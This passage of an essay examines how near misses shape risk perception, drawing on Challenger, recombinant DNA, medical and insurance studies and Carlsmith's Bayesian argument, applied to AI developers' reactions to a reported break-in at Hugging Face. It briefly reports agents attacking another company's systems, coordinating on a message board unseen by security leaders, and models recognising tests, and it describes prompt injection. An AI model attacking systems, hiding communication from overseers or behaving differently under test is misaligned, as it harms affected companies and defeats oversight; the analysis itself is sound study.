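The two interpretations differ in strength. In these experiments, a vulnerable near miss mostly returned precautions to the level seen in people who had heard of no near miss, so its main effect was to prevent false reassurance. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, traced part of that reassurance to optimism. People who had escaped without obvious damage felt more optimistic in general and did less to protect themselves, although their willingness to take risks was unchanged.

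Most of these choices were hypothetical, and real storms sometimes produce less complacency. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina, where people evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave.

AI developers can interpret the Hugging Face break-in as a resilient near miss if they focus on how Hugging Face caught the attackers, or as a vulnerable one if they focus on how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents. Nobody seems to have asked developers how they interpreted it.

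### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Near misses can reassure individuals and, as they accumulate, change what a whole organisation considers acceptable. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Vice recounts that NASA had known of weaknesses in the seals since 1977 and that earlier flights had come back with damaged ones.

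In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed safety rules, although many people assumed that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. The teams repeatedly found damage the design did not allow for, formally recorded it as a problem, analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and flew again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat departures from what they first expected as normal because nothing terrible follows.

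The space shuttle's original design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings that sealed the joints in its booster rockets. When a flight in 1981 returned with an eroded ring, engineers calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint, so they began to accept some erosion. When gas got past the first ring on later flights, they relied on the second as a backup. They had an analysis to support each judgement, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

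The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The argument had focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool conditions. The warning in NASA's experience became clear only when the commission investigating the accident also looked at the undamaged flights. Only three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or warmer had shown damage, compared with all four of the colder ones.

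In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially when they work as agents. Models do not follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can make this worse with prompt injection, hiding hostile instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Companies let models take consequential actions anyway, and because this usually goes well, they become less careful or drop human review. In Rehberger's view, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

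Many coding agents, for example, ask for permission before they run a command, and developers can usually turn these requests off. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands in a row will be tempted to do so.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to the essay in a post of the same title. He had worried for some time that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused a headline-grabbing economic loss. The break-ins of 2026 made headlines, but the agents at Hugging Face were not following an attacker's hidden instructions, as they would be in a prompt injection. Willison summarises Vaughan's idea as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. Vaughan's account of NASA is more worrying, because a company could drift in the same way while following all its own procedures.

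Rehberger and Willison are experienced observers, but neither measured how often developers skip reviews or whether the rate is rising. OpenAI's missed signs only partly fit the pattern. Testing continued after one team saw the agents' message board, much as NASA continued its flights, but the leaders of the security response did not know about the board, so they could not have become used to it.

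### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

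After 100 clean runs, the true rate of harmful actions could still be about 3%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the developer who approved 200 harmless commands can rule out only rates above about 1.5%. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 commands a day would do something harmful about three times a day.

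Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which puts the risk per flight below about 12% with 95% confidence. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100. NASA could not tell from those flights who was right, because even at the engineers' estimate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

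The rule also depends on someone noticing every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Finally, the rule depends on future runs resembling past ones, which they may not if the model can recognise a test.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had a similar change of mood in the 1970s. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend some kinds of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

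In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years. By then many biologists thought they had overreacted. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

A clean record alone would not have justified that confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories had completed 3,000 experiments without harm by 1978. The true accident rate could still have been as high as one per 1,000 experiments, which is far too high if an accident could start an epidemic. Because the researchers had worked under containment, their record also gave little evidence of what would happen without it.

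There was better evidence, however. K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, survived poorly in the human gut. Biologists discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium was unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the feared outcome directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus.

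The historian Susan Wright objected that much of the evidence concerned one weakened strain, K-12, and that policymakers under scientific and commercial pressure stretched it to cover other organisms. Her criticism of how quickly the rules loosened is fair, but loosening them for work with K-12 was warranted because the decision rested on tests and an understanding of the biology. In 2008 Berg wrote that decades of experiments had caused no known harm to public health.

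AI developers have a harder time relying on reassuring results. The bacterium K-12 was much the same in 1979 as in 1975, so the reassuring results about it still applied, but results from one AI model may not apply to its successor. AI developers also have no equivalent of the mouse experiment for an AI takeover, since a test safe enough to run may not show how a model would behave with real power.

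### What tips the balance

Experience can lower or raise felt risk, depending on what happens. Routine success and escapes without visible damage reassure people, while visible damage tends to prevent that reassurance. A sense of control also matters. Among the offshore workers Rundmo studied, emotional reactions to a hazard depended on how controllable they thought it was.

People also differ in how they interpret the same event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* introduces a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online volunteers, that measures a person's tendency to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. Scores predicted how people responded to a hypothetical near miss. This trait could help explain why the same incident alarms some developers and not others.

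Prior beliefs should also affect how people interpret a harmless incident. Someone who already expects agents to attack other systems can reasonably treat it as a warning, while someone who doesn't expect this may reasonably take it as evidence that these incidents end well.

Managers can influence how people interpret near misses. Madsen and colleagues studied problems recorded on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. According to Design World, NASA was more likely to recognise near misses as such when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised the project's importance. Much less is known about how colleagues influence one another. Dillon has called for research on which view prevails when people who feel they coped talk with people who feel they were lucky.

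## Is it rational to grow more worried after an event one expected?

Altman first wrote about the dangers of AI more than a decade before the Hugging Face break-in, yet he still felt the break-in viscerally. Someone who already expects AI systems to misbehave seems to have little reason to become more worried when they do. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people who can foresee that something they will later see will frighten them should ask why they are not that worried already.

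Carlsmith wrote his essay while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, and was not an AI developer at the time. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. The essay combines one person's testimony, about his own reactions to new models, with probability theory that applies to anyone.

He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments and took them seriously, but they did not feel real. He could picture charred cities for nuclear war and hazmat suits for pandemics, but for AI he had only nanobots, which he was bad at imagining. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford how to picture an AI killing everyone, the answer was "whirling knives". For some time he thought his calm might be a sign that the arguments were wrong.

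That changed when Carlsmith used the language models of early 2023. He knew that models improved steadily with more data and computing power, and he had expected fast progress, but part of him was still surprised. He describes the feeling as a "fire alarm". That April he opened a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated village and held a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel more strongly that humans might be living in a simulation too, although a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier and he had not doubted it. He concluded that he had known the facts all along without feeling them, like a patient who has always known that people die but feels it only when a doctor shows them the scans.

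### Today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's

Carlsmith's argument rests on a rule of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that a danger is real and E the event that an incident happens. Write P(H | E) for the probability of H once a person knows that E has happened. Since the incident will either happen or not:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Today's probability therefore equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they decided the devil had held her back. Both outcomes raised their estimate of her guilt, which breaks the rule because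 an average cannot be lower than all the numbers that go into it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. An incident is 60% likely if the danger is real and 20% likely if it is not. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and 60 of those would have an incident. Of the other 900, 180 would have an incident. So 60 of the 240 situations with an incident involve a real danger, and seeing an incident should raise the developer's estimate to 25%.

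The table compares this case with one in which the developer expects an incident whether or not the danger is real.

| | Incident is informative | Incident is likely either way |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident if the danger is real | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of an incident if it is not | 20% | 85% |
| Overall chance of an incident | 24% | 86% |
| Estimate of the danger after an incident | 25% | 11% |
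| Estimate of the danger after no incident | 5% | 4% |
| Weighted average of the two estimates | 10% | 10% |

In the second case, the incident moves the estimate by only about one percentage point. Under the rule, the estimate after an event can never exceed the earlier estimate divided by the probability the person had given the event. A developer who was 86% sure of an incident can go from 10% to at most 11.6%, however closely the incident is tied to the danger. To rise from 10% to 50%, the developer must have thought the incident no more than 20% likely.

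The rule lets people predict the direction of a change in their estimate but limits the size of the change they can predict. The developer in the second column can be 86% sure of becoming slightly more worried, because the less likely outcome would lower the estimate by much more. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there would be big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell them so. Most likely they will see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks very capable AI is probable and carries a small risk can expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches.

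By the same rule, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith broke this rule. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 8% if such systems are built. He soon realised that he would be much more scared than an 8% risk warrants if he faced machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his estimate.

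### What a large jump means

If a developer was 86% sure an incident would happen and still raises their estimate of the risk from 10% to 50% afterward, the earlier estimate was too low, the later one is too high, or the incident involved something the developer had not expected. More than one of these can be true.

Carlsmith usually trusts the later self because it has seen more. He compares it to a soldier at the front, who knows what a casualty is in a way that a journalist with the correct number of casualties may not. He recognises exceptions, such as a passenger with a phobia of flying, who can predict that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane is in the air but has no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. He also thinks that a later self who turns out to be calmer deserves the same trust, since otherwise only bad news would count.

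Research on learning from experience gives some support to both answers. People tend to underweight rare failures they have never seen, which suggests that a developer was too calm before the incident. But people may also overweight recent failures, which would make the developer's estimate least reliable in the days just after one. A developer might do better to trust the estimate they hold some months later, provided they have not forgotten what happened.

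Whether the earlier or the later estimate is right, the inconsistency between them can lead people to make choices they later regret. Carlsmith imagines someone in 2023 who thinks that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if a future GPT-6 turned out to be "scary smart". A ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe comes would then be worth $20 to them, so they would gladly agree now to sell it for $30 if the model turns out that way. When the model arrives and frightens them into an estimate of 50%, they have to sell the ticket for $30 even though they now value it at $50. Nobody could collect on such a bet, but people can regret other choices for the same reason, and Carlsmith gives the example of how much safety work they did while they were still calm.

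Someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should still, in Carlsmith's view, just say "oops" rather than keep the old estimate for the sake of consistency. He also warns against reading too much into changes in very small numbers. A person asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. The second figure is ten billion times the first, even though the person has learned nothing new.

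### When the details are news

A person can expect an incident and still be surprised by what kind it is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the break-in "an absolutely wild incident" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence. The *Personal Statement on AI Risk* describes surprise at the agents' self-sacrifice.

Suppose the second example included such details. The developer still expects an incident with 95% probability if the danger is real and 85% if it is not. But an incident can now be either ordinary, such as one agent entering a system that was left unsecured, or strange, with hundreds of agents organising an attack.

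| What happens | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange incident | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Ordinary incident | 55% | 75% | 8% |
| No incident | 5% | 15% | 4% |

A strange incident triples the estimate, even though the developer was nearly certain that something would go wrong. The averaging rule still holds, so an ordinary incident should have left the developer calmer than before. Anyone who defends a jump in worry by pointing to the details of the break-in should therefore be able to describe an incident that would have reassured them. If every possible incident would have alarmed them, they are reasoning like the accusers in the witch trials Spee described.

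Details of an event can also emerge late. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A developer who followed the case could reasonably have become more worried weeks after hearing about it.

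Developers may also have evidence that outsiders lack. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the attack was a highly capable research model that only its own staff could use. Access to that model could justify more worry among insiders than outsiders, but it does not by itself justify a jump in worry after the attack. The averaging rule applies to whatever evidence a person has, so someone who had worked with the model for months should already have taken its abilities into account. An outsider who learned of both the model and the attack on the same day had more new evidence to consider. A jump is easier to justify for insiders who read the agents' messages afterwards and found something their earlier work with the model had not shown them.

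### Slow learning and changing moods

Several readers objected to parts of Carlsmith's argument. Basil Halperin replied that rational people can learn very slowly about a process whose long-run trend changes slowly, and that this makes their updates predictable. He pointed to work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, where expectations about interest rates seem to shift in predictable directions.

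Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on a fast trend, and that a year of striking progress is 60% likely on the fast trend and 40% likely otherwise. Five striking years in a row would raise the estimate to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36% and finally 46%. At the start, the researcher would have given such a run only about a 2% chance, so they had no reason to expect it, even though in hindsight they seem to have made the same mistake five times. Stephanie Chan's repeated surprise at the pace of AI could have arisen in this way. This explanation becomes weaker with each striking year, because a researcher who has come to think a fast trend is likely should be less surprised by the next one.

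Another reader challenged Carlsmith's claim that people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards the truth. Carlsmith had used it to argue that steadily growing worry is a warning sign in someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely. The reader imagined a person who expects a 1% chance of catastrophe every year until 2050 and none after that. This person grows calmer each year, even if catastrophe comes in the last one. Carlsmith's claim holds on average. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives a case in which two hypotheses start at 50% each, and the data should, on average, raise the true one to 60%. Individual runs of evidence can still mislead, as Carlsmith's waterfall example shows, so growing worry is a reason to check one's earlier estimate but does not prove it was wrong.

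Carlsmith also admitted that his worry varied from day to day. Sometimes he could not see how things would go well, and sometimes the argument for catastrophe seemed too specific to believe. He thought such swings were acceptable if they averaged out. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that someone at 20% should have at most a two-thirds chance of moving to 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of moving back, so the chance of ten complete swings should be below half a percent. Carlsmith replied that this sounded right.

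Grace suggested that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which part they are thinking about. If so, an incident could raise a developer's worry by reminding them of old arguments. The higher estimate might be better, but it would not reflect new evidence, and it would probably fall again once the developer thought about something else.

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a blog post, accepts that Carlsmith made a mistake but traces it to a failure of imagination, arguing that he was poorly calibrated because he had never pictured the future he claimed to expect in any detail. The two diagnoses are compatible, and Carlsmith has since moved towards the second. In *Fake thinking and real thinking* (2025), he describes picturing people he knows at Anthropic trying to use Claude for safety research, once succeeding and once failing,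 and then imagining having been wrong in each direction. Picturing both outcomes matters because someone who imagines only disasters could arrive at an estimate that is too high.

### Fear without a change of belief

This reasoning treats a jump in fear as a jump in probability. Carlsmith expresses his gut feelings as percentages, but felt risk can differ from judged risk, and the averaging rule applies only to judged risk.

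*Alief and Belief* (2008), by the philosopher Tamar Gendler, begins with the Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors who believe the glass will hold may still be frightened to step onto it. To explain such cases, Gendler proposes a mental state called alief. She describes a typical alief as a representation, a feeling and a pattern of behaviour linked by association, which a person's surroundings or thoughts can activate. On the Skywalk, the three parts would be the sight of the drop, the fear and the urge to step back.

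If felt risk works like this, a developer can without inconsistency be calm today while certain of being terrified tomorrow. A visitor in the Skywalk's car park can predict being afraid on the glass without having any reason to think it more likely to break. Carlsmith partly allows for this when he writes that "realization is an art distinct from belief". On this account, his argument applies only to developers who raised their estimates of the risk when they became afraid.

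Other philosophers doubt that alief is needed. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. A nervous visitor, for example, may not be quite sure the glass is safe. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, holds that people who sincerely assert something but often act and react as if it were false are in an in-between state, where it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. A developer who agreed for years that AI might kill everyone, but never felt or did anything about it, could have been in that state. If so, an incident that frightened them would have turned a partial belief into a full one, and Carlsmith would be right that their earlier calm was a mistake.

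The answer may differ from person to person. *Alief or belief?* suggests that someone with a phobia of heights may need a different explanation from someone who hesitates before stepping on the glass. For developers, the best available test is whether their stated odds changed along with their fear. Behaviour is a poorer guide, because aliefs are supposed to affect behaviour directly. Altman gave no odds from before or after the break-in, so his reaction fits either explanation.

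## Do people who feel a risk make better decisions about it?

Fear that is stronger than the evidence warrants could still be useful if it makes people take precautions they had been putting off, but it could also make them take the wrong ones. People who feel at risk seem more likely to act, but doctors, homeowners and travellers often guard against whatever went wrong last, and sometimes increase another danger by doing so. None of the studies behind these findings tested AI developers, so any lesson for developers is extrapolated from other hazards.

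### Feeling at risk and getting vaccinated

Flu vaccination makes it simple to compare felt and judged risk, because people can report both and researchers can check later who got the vaccine. Weinstein, Kwitel and McCaul (2007) asked people how likely they were to catch flu, and whether they would feel that they were going to catch it if they had no shot. The feeling predicted later vaccination better than the estimate did. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, was how much regret people expected to feel. Expected regret is a forecast of an emotion rather than present fear, so the result only partly supports the idea that fear drives action.

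Liao, Wong and Fielding (2013), in *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, followed 505 students and employees of a Hong Kong university from one flu season to the next. Feeling at risk in early 2009 predicted vaccination better than a probability judgement did. The swine flu pandemic began between the two surveys and may have changed how people felt before they decided whether to get vaccinated, so it is more impressive that the earlier feeling still predicted their choice.

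But people who feel at risk may differ from others in ways that also lead them to get vaccinated, such as having a doctor who recommends it. Experiments can address this problem by raising one group's sense of risk and comparing its intentions or behaviour with those of a control group. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) pooled such experiments. The average effect was 0.31 on intentions and 0.23 on behaviour, measured as the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

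Suppose half of a control group would take some precaution. If people's readiness to act follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 would raise that share to about 59%. When experimenters also convinced people that the precaution worked and that they could take it, the effect on behaviour was 0.45, which would raise the share to about 67%.

Sheeran and his colleagues counted four things as a sense of risk: the estimated likelihood of harm, its severity, fear in the moment, and expected emotions such as regret. The average effect therefore reflects people's judgements as well as their feelings. But raising people's estimates of likelihood changed their behaviour more when their fear or their sense of severity rose too, so the feeling probably adds to the effect. The review left out experiments that failed to raise the sense of risk, so it shows what happens once people feel more at risk, not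 how easy it is to make them feel that way.

If the same holds for AI developers, an incident should most affect those who can do something about it, such as an engineer who can stop a training run. Many of the engineer's colleagues have no obvious way to respond.

In the flu studies, getting vaccinated was nearly always a good decision, because medical research had already shown that the vaccine is worth having. Frightened AI developers have no action that research has shown to help. They might delay a release, move to a safety team, resign, or work harder so that their own company reaches powerful AI before a rival does, but people who agree about the risk disagree about which of these reduce it.

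### What the card game shows

A well-known case for trusting feeling comes from the Iowa gambling task, the card game in which patients with prefrontal damage kept returning to the losing decks even when they understood the game. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, without knowing when the game will end. Every ten cards from either of the two bad decks bring $1,000 in winnings and $1,250 in losses, an average loss of $25 a card. Every ten from either of the good decks bring $500 in winnings and $250 in losses, an average gain of $25 a card.

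Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, stopped the game after 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. Healthy players began to prefer the good decks before they could explain which decks were good. By then, their skin conductance was already changing before they drew from a bad deck. The patients never showed this change.

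The researchers took this as support for Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that people learn to associate options with bodily feelings. These feelings then deter or encourage them when they choose, sometimes without their noticing. If that is right, a developer who knows the argument about AI risk but has no feeling about it lacks something that good decisions require.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players had known more than the open-ended questions revealed. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would keep if they could have only one. In every round, most students given the detailed questionnaire could identify a good deck. Nearly everyone who chose well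 could also give figures that justified the choice. If anything, players were better at naming the good decks than at choosing them.

Other results weaken the evidence from skin conductance and from the patients. When another team gave the good decks the larger swings, players' skin responded more strongly before they drew from a good deck, even though they clearly preferred those decks. The response may reflect uncertainty about the next card. The original order of the cards also makes the bad decks look best at the start, and one of them pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, of $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove that early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage played about as well as healthy people, so the patients' difficulty with the original game may have been in giving up a first impression.

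In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their theory concerns emotion, whether or not the player is aware of it. They argued that a player needs an emotional signal to abandon a deck that used to pay. They also acknowledged that on some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the theory could be true but that all the existing evidence could be explained without it.

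The game's results are consistent with the idea that feeling improves decisions, but they do not establish it. The game is also unusually well suited to learning by feel, because the decks never change and players see the result of every choice immediately. Even so, a player who judged by the first nine cards would feel good about a deck that loses money overall.

### One complicated birth

Obstetricians also learn quickly how their decisions turn out, but each patient is different. The health economist Manasvini Singh studied 21 years of records from two academic hospitals, covering 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors. UMass Amherst, where Singh worked at the time, reports that after a caesarean with complications, doctors were 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver the next patient's baby vaginally, depending on the statistical model. After a vaginal delivery with complications,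 they were 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient.

Even the largest of these figures means that only about one birth in 40 went differently, but the changes seem to have made outcomes slightly worse. Li and Colby (2021) report in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on Singh's study, that the probability of the mother or baby dying rose slightly after switching. Mothers and babies were also less likely to go straight home.

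Only the immediately preceding delivery had any influence. The effect disappeared when more than 72 hours separated the two births, which is consistent with a vivid memory fading. Doctors with more experience switched more often.

Bapu Jena, a physician and health economist, pointed out in Tradeoffs that both hospitals were in the same state and that the records do not show how the doctors had planned to deliver each baby. Jena still found the analysis fairly convincing. Singh also had no measure of the doctors' feelings, and neither did the researchers who studied warfarin, flood insurance and travel after terrorist attacks. They all observed what people did after a bad event, and fear or regret is only a likely explanation.

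Li and Colby note that switching after a bad result can be sensible if the next case closely resembles the last one. But two women who give birth one after the other under the same doctor usually have little in common medically.

### Warfarin after a bleed

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause a stroke. Warfarin makes a stroke less likely by preventing blood clots, but it can also cause serious bleeding, so doctors who treat the condition have to weigh one danger against the other.

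Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used Ontario health records to find 530 doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a serious bleed while taking warfarin. They compared the last other patient each doctor treated in the 90 days before the bleed with the first other patient treated in the 90 days after it. Of the patients treated before, 48.5% received warfarin, compared with 41.9% of those treated after. The researchers made the same comparison for 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin, and repeated both comparisons for later periods.

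The table gives the odds of prescribing warfarin relative to the odds before the event, adjusted for differences between patients. A figure below 1 means doctors prescribed it less.

| Days since the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

The reductions after a bleed were statistically significant in the three later periods and borderline in the first. None of the changes after a stroke were significant. The figure of 0.60 means prescribing fell from about 48% of patients to about 36%. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, another type of heart drug, did not change, so the doctors had not become more cautious about drugs in general.

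The doctors' new caution probably did their patients more harm than good. More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of a stroke, and other studies had found that only 30–60% of suitable patients were taking warfarin. One bleed is also weak evidence about the risk. If a doctor bases an estimate on 1,000 earlier patients, of whom 30 bled, one more bleed raises it from 3.0% to 3.1%.

Choudhry and colleagues suggest that dramatic bleeds are easy to remember, and that doctors regret harm from a drug they prescribed more than harm from a drug they withheld. The second explanation depends on the stroke results, which are less certain than the bleed results. The study was only large enough to reliably detect an increase of about 30% or more in the odds of prescribing, and the figures for the later periods lean toward an increase.

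Some evidence suggests that a patient's stroke also affects what doctors prescribe. In *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*, Nicholls, Brehaut and colleagues (2014) surveyed 335 Canadian doctors. Those who had seen a patient suffer a stroke while not on warfarin were more willing to prescribe it to patients described in short case histories. But the survey measured what doctors said they would do, and only about a third of those contacted replied. The Ontario records show actual prescriptions and deserve more weight.

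AI developers' sense of risk may be similarly lopsided. When a developer's own agents attack another company, the harm is easy to trace to the developer's decision. If the developer delays a tool that would have found a security flaw, or never writes a test that would have exposed a dangerous model, the harm may be just as large but will be hard to trace to anyone's choice.

### Flood insurance

American homeowners make a similar decision every year about whether to buy flood insurance, because ordinary home insurance does not cover floods. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared flood insurance purchases with the dates of large regional floods over 18 years. The number of insured homeowners in a flooded community rose by up to 9%, then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable. The federal government sets the price and does not raise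 it for homes that flood, so price changes cannot explain the pattern.

Most communities have decades of flood records, so residents should have learned little from one more flood. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years, or 10% a year. A sixth flood the following year raises the rate to about 12%. A resident who considers only the last ten years, which had one flood, would raise their estimate from 10% to about 18%, then lower it again as the floods faded from memory. Gallagher (2014) found that a model in which people forget or never learned about past floods fitted flood insurance purchases better than one in which they used the full record. Gallagher adds that residents behaved this way even though detailed flood maps summarise the older information for them.

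The decline may have happened partly because some of the frightened people moved away and newcomers had never seen the flood. Insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which supports this explanation. The average level of worry at AI companies that hire quickly could fall in the same way, even if everyone who lived through an incident remains worried.

News coverage had an effect too. In communities that stayed dry but received the same local television as a flooded one, insurance take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community. Homeowners there responded equally whether or not the flooded community had a flood history like their own, so they did not seem to consider how much the flood revealed about their own risk.

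Unlike the doctors, many of these homeowners probably made a better decision after the event. Most researchers think too few Americans have flood insurance, so even a temporary rise in coverage may leave people better off. Gallagher is cautious, because most homeowners pay 30–40% more than their expected losses and some may buy cover they don't need. If the rise was an improvement, the mistake was letting the policies lapse. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing policies could preserve the benefit after the memory has faded.

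### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argued that some of them drove instead, and that the extra driving killed more people than had died as passengers on the four hijacked planes. David Myers reported in the Los Angeles Times (2004) that Gigerenzer had found 350 more road deaths in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months of the previous five years. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a full year.

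In a reply subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, critics objected to the inference. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. Air travel fell and driving increased, but the people who cancelled flights may have stayed at home while others drove more for unrelated reasons. About 42,000 people a year died on American roads at the time, so 350 extra deaths in three months raised the total by only about 3%, which could have several causes.

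The number of deaths caused by fear of flying is therefore uncertain. In late 2001, before the data were available, Myers made a separate estimate of about 800 extra deaths in a year, roughly half of Gigerenzer's later figure. He assumed that Americans would fly 20% less and drive half of the miles they no longer flew.

There is much less doubt that driving was more dangerous than flying. According to National Safety Council figures that Myers quoted in the Los Angeles Times, a mile of road travel in the late 1990s was 37 times as deadly for Americans as a mile on an airliner. Flying would have had to become more than 37 times as dangerous before driving was safer.

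*Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that Spaniards also avoided trains for a time after bombs killed train passengers in Madrid on 11 March 2004, but that there was no matching rise in road deaths. Fear changed behaviour in both countries, but whether the change did any harm depended on what people did instead.

### When the last event is a good guide

In all four cases, people acted to prevent a repeat of the harm they had just seen or heard about. The effect of a bad event often fades, but it can last long after the shock. It lasted less than three days among obstetricians and up to nine years among homeowners. Among doctors who prescribed warfarin, it was greater after three months than at the start and was still present after a year.

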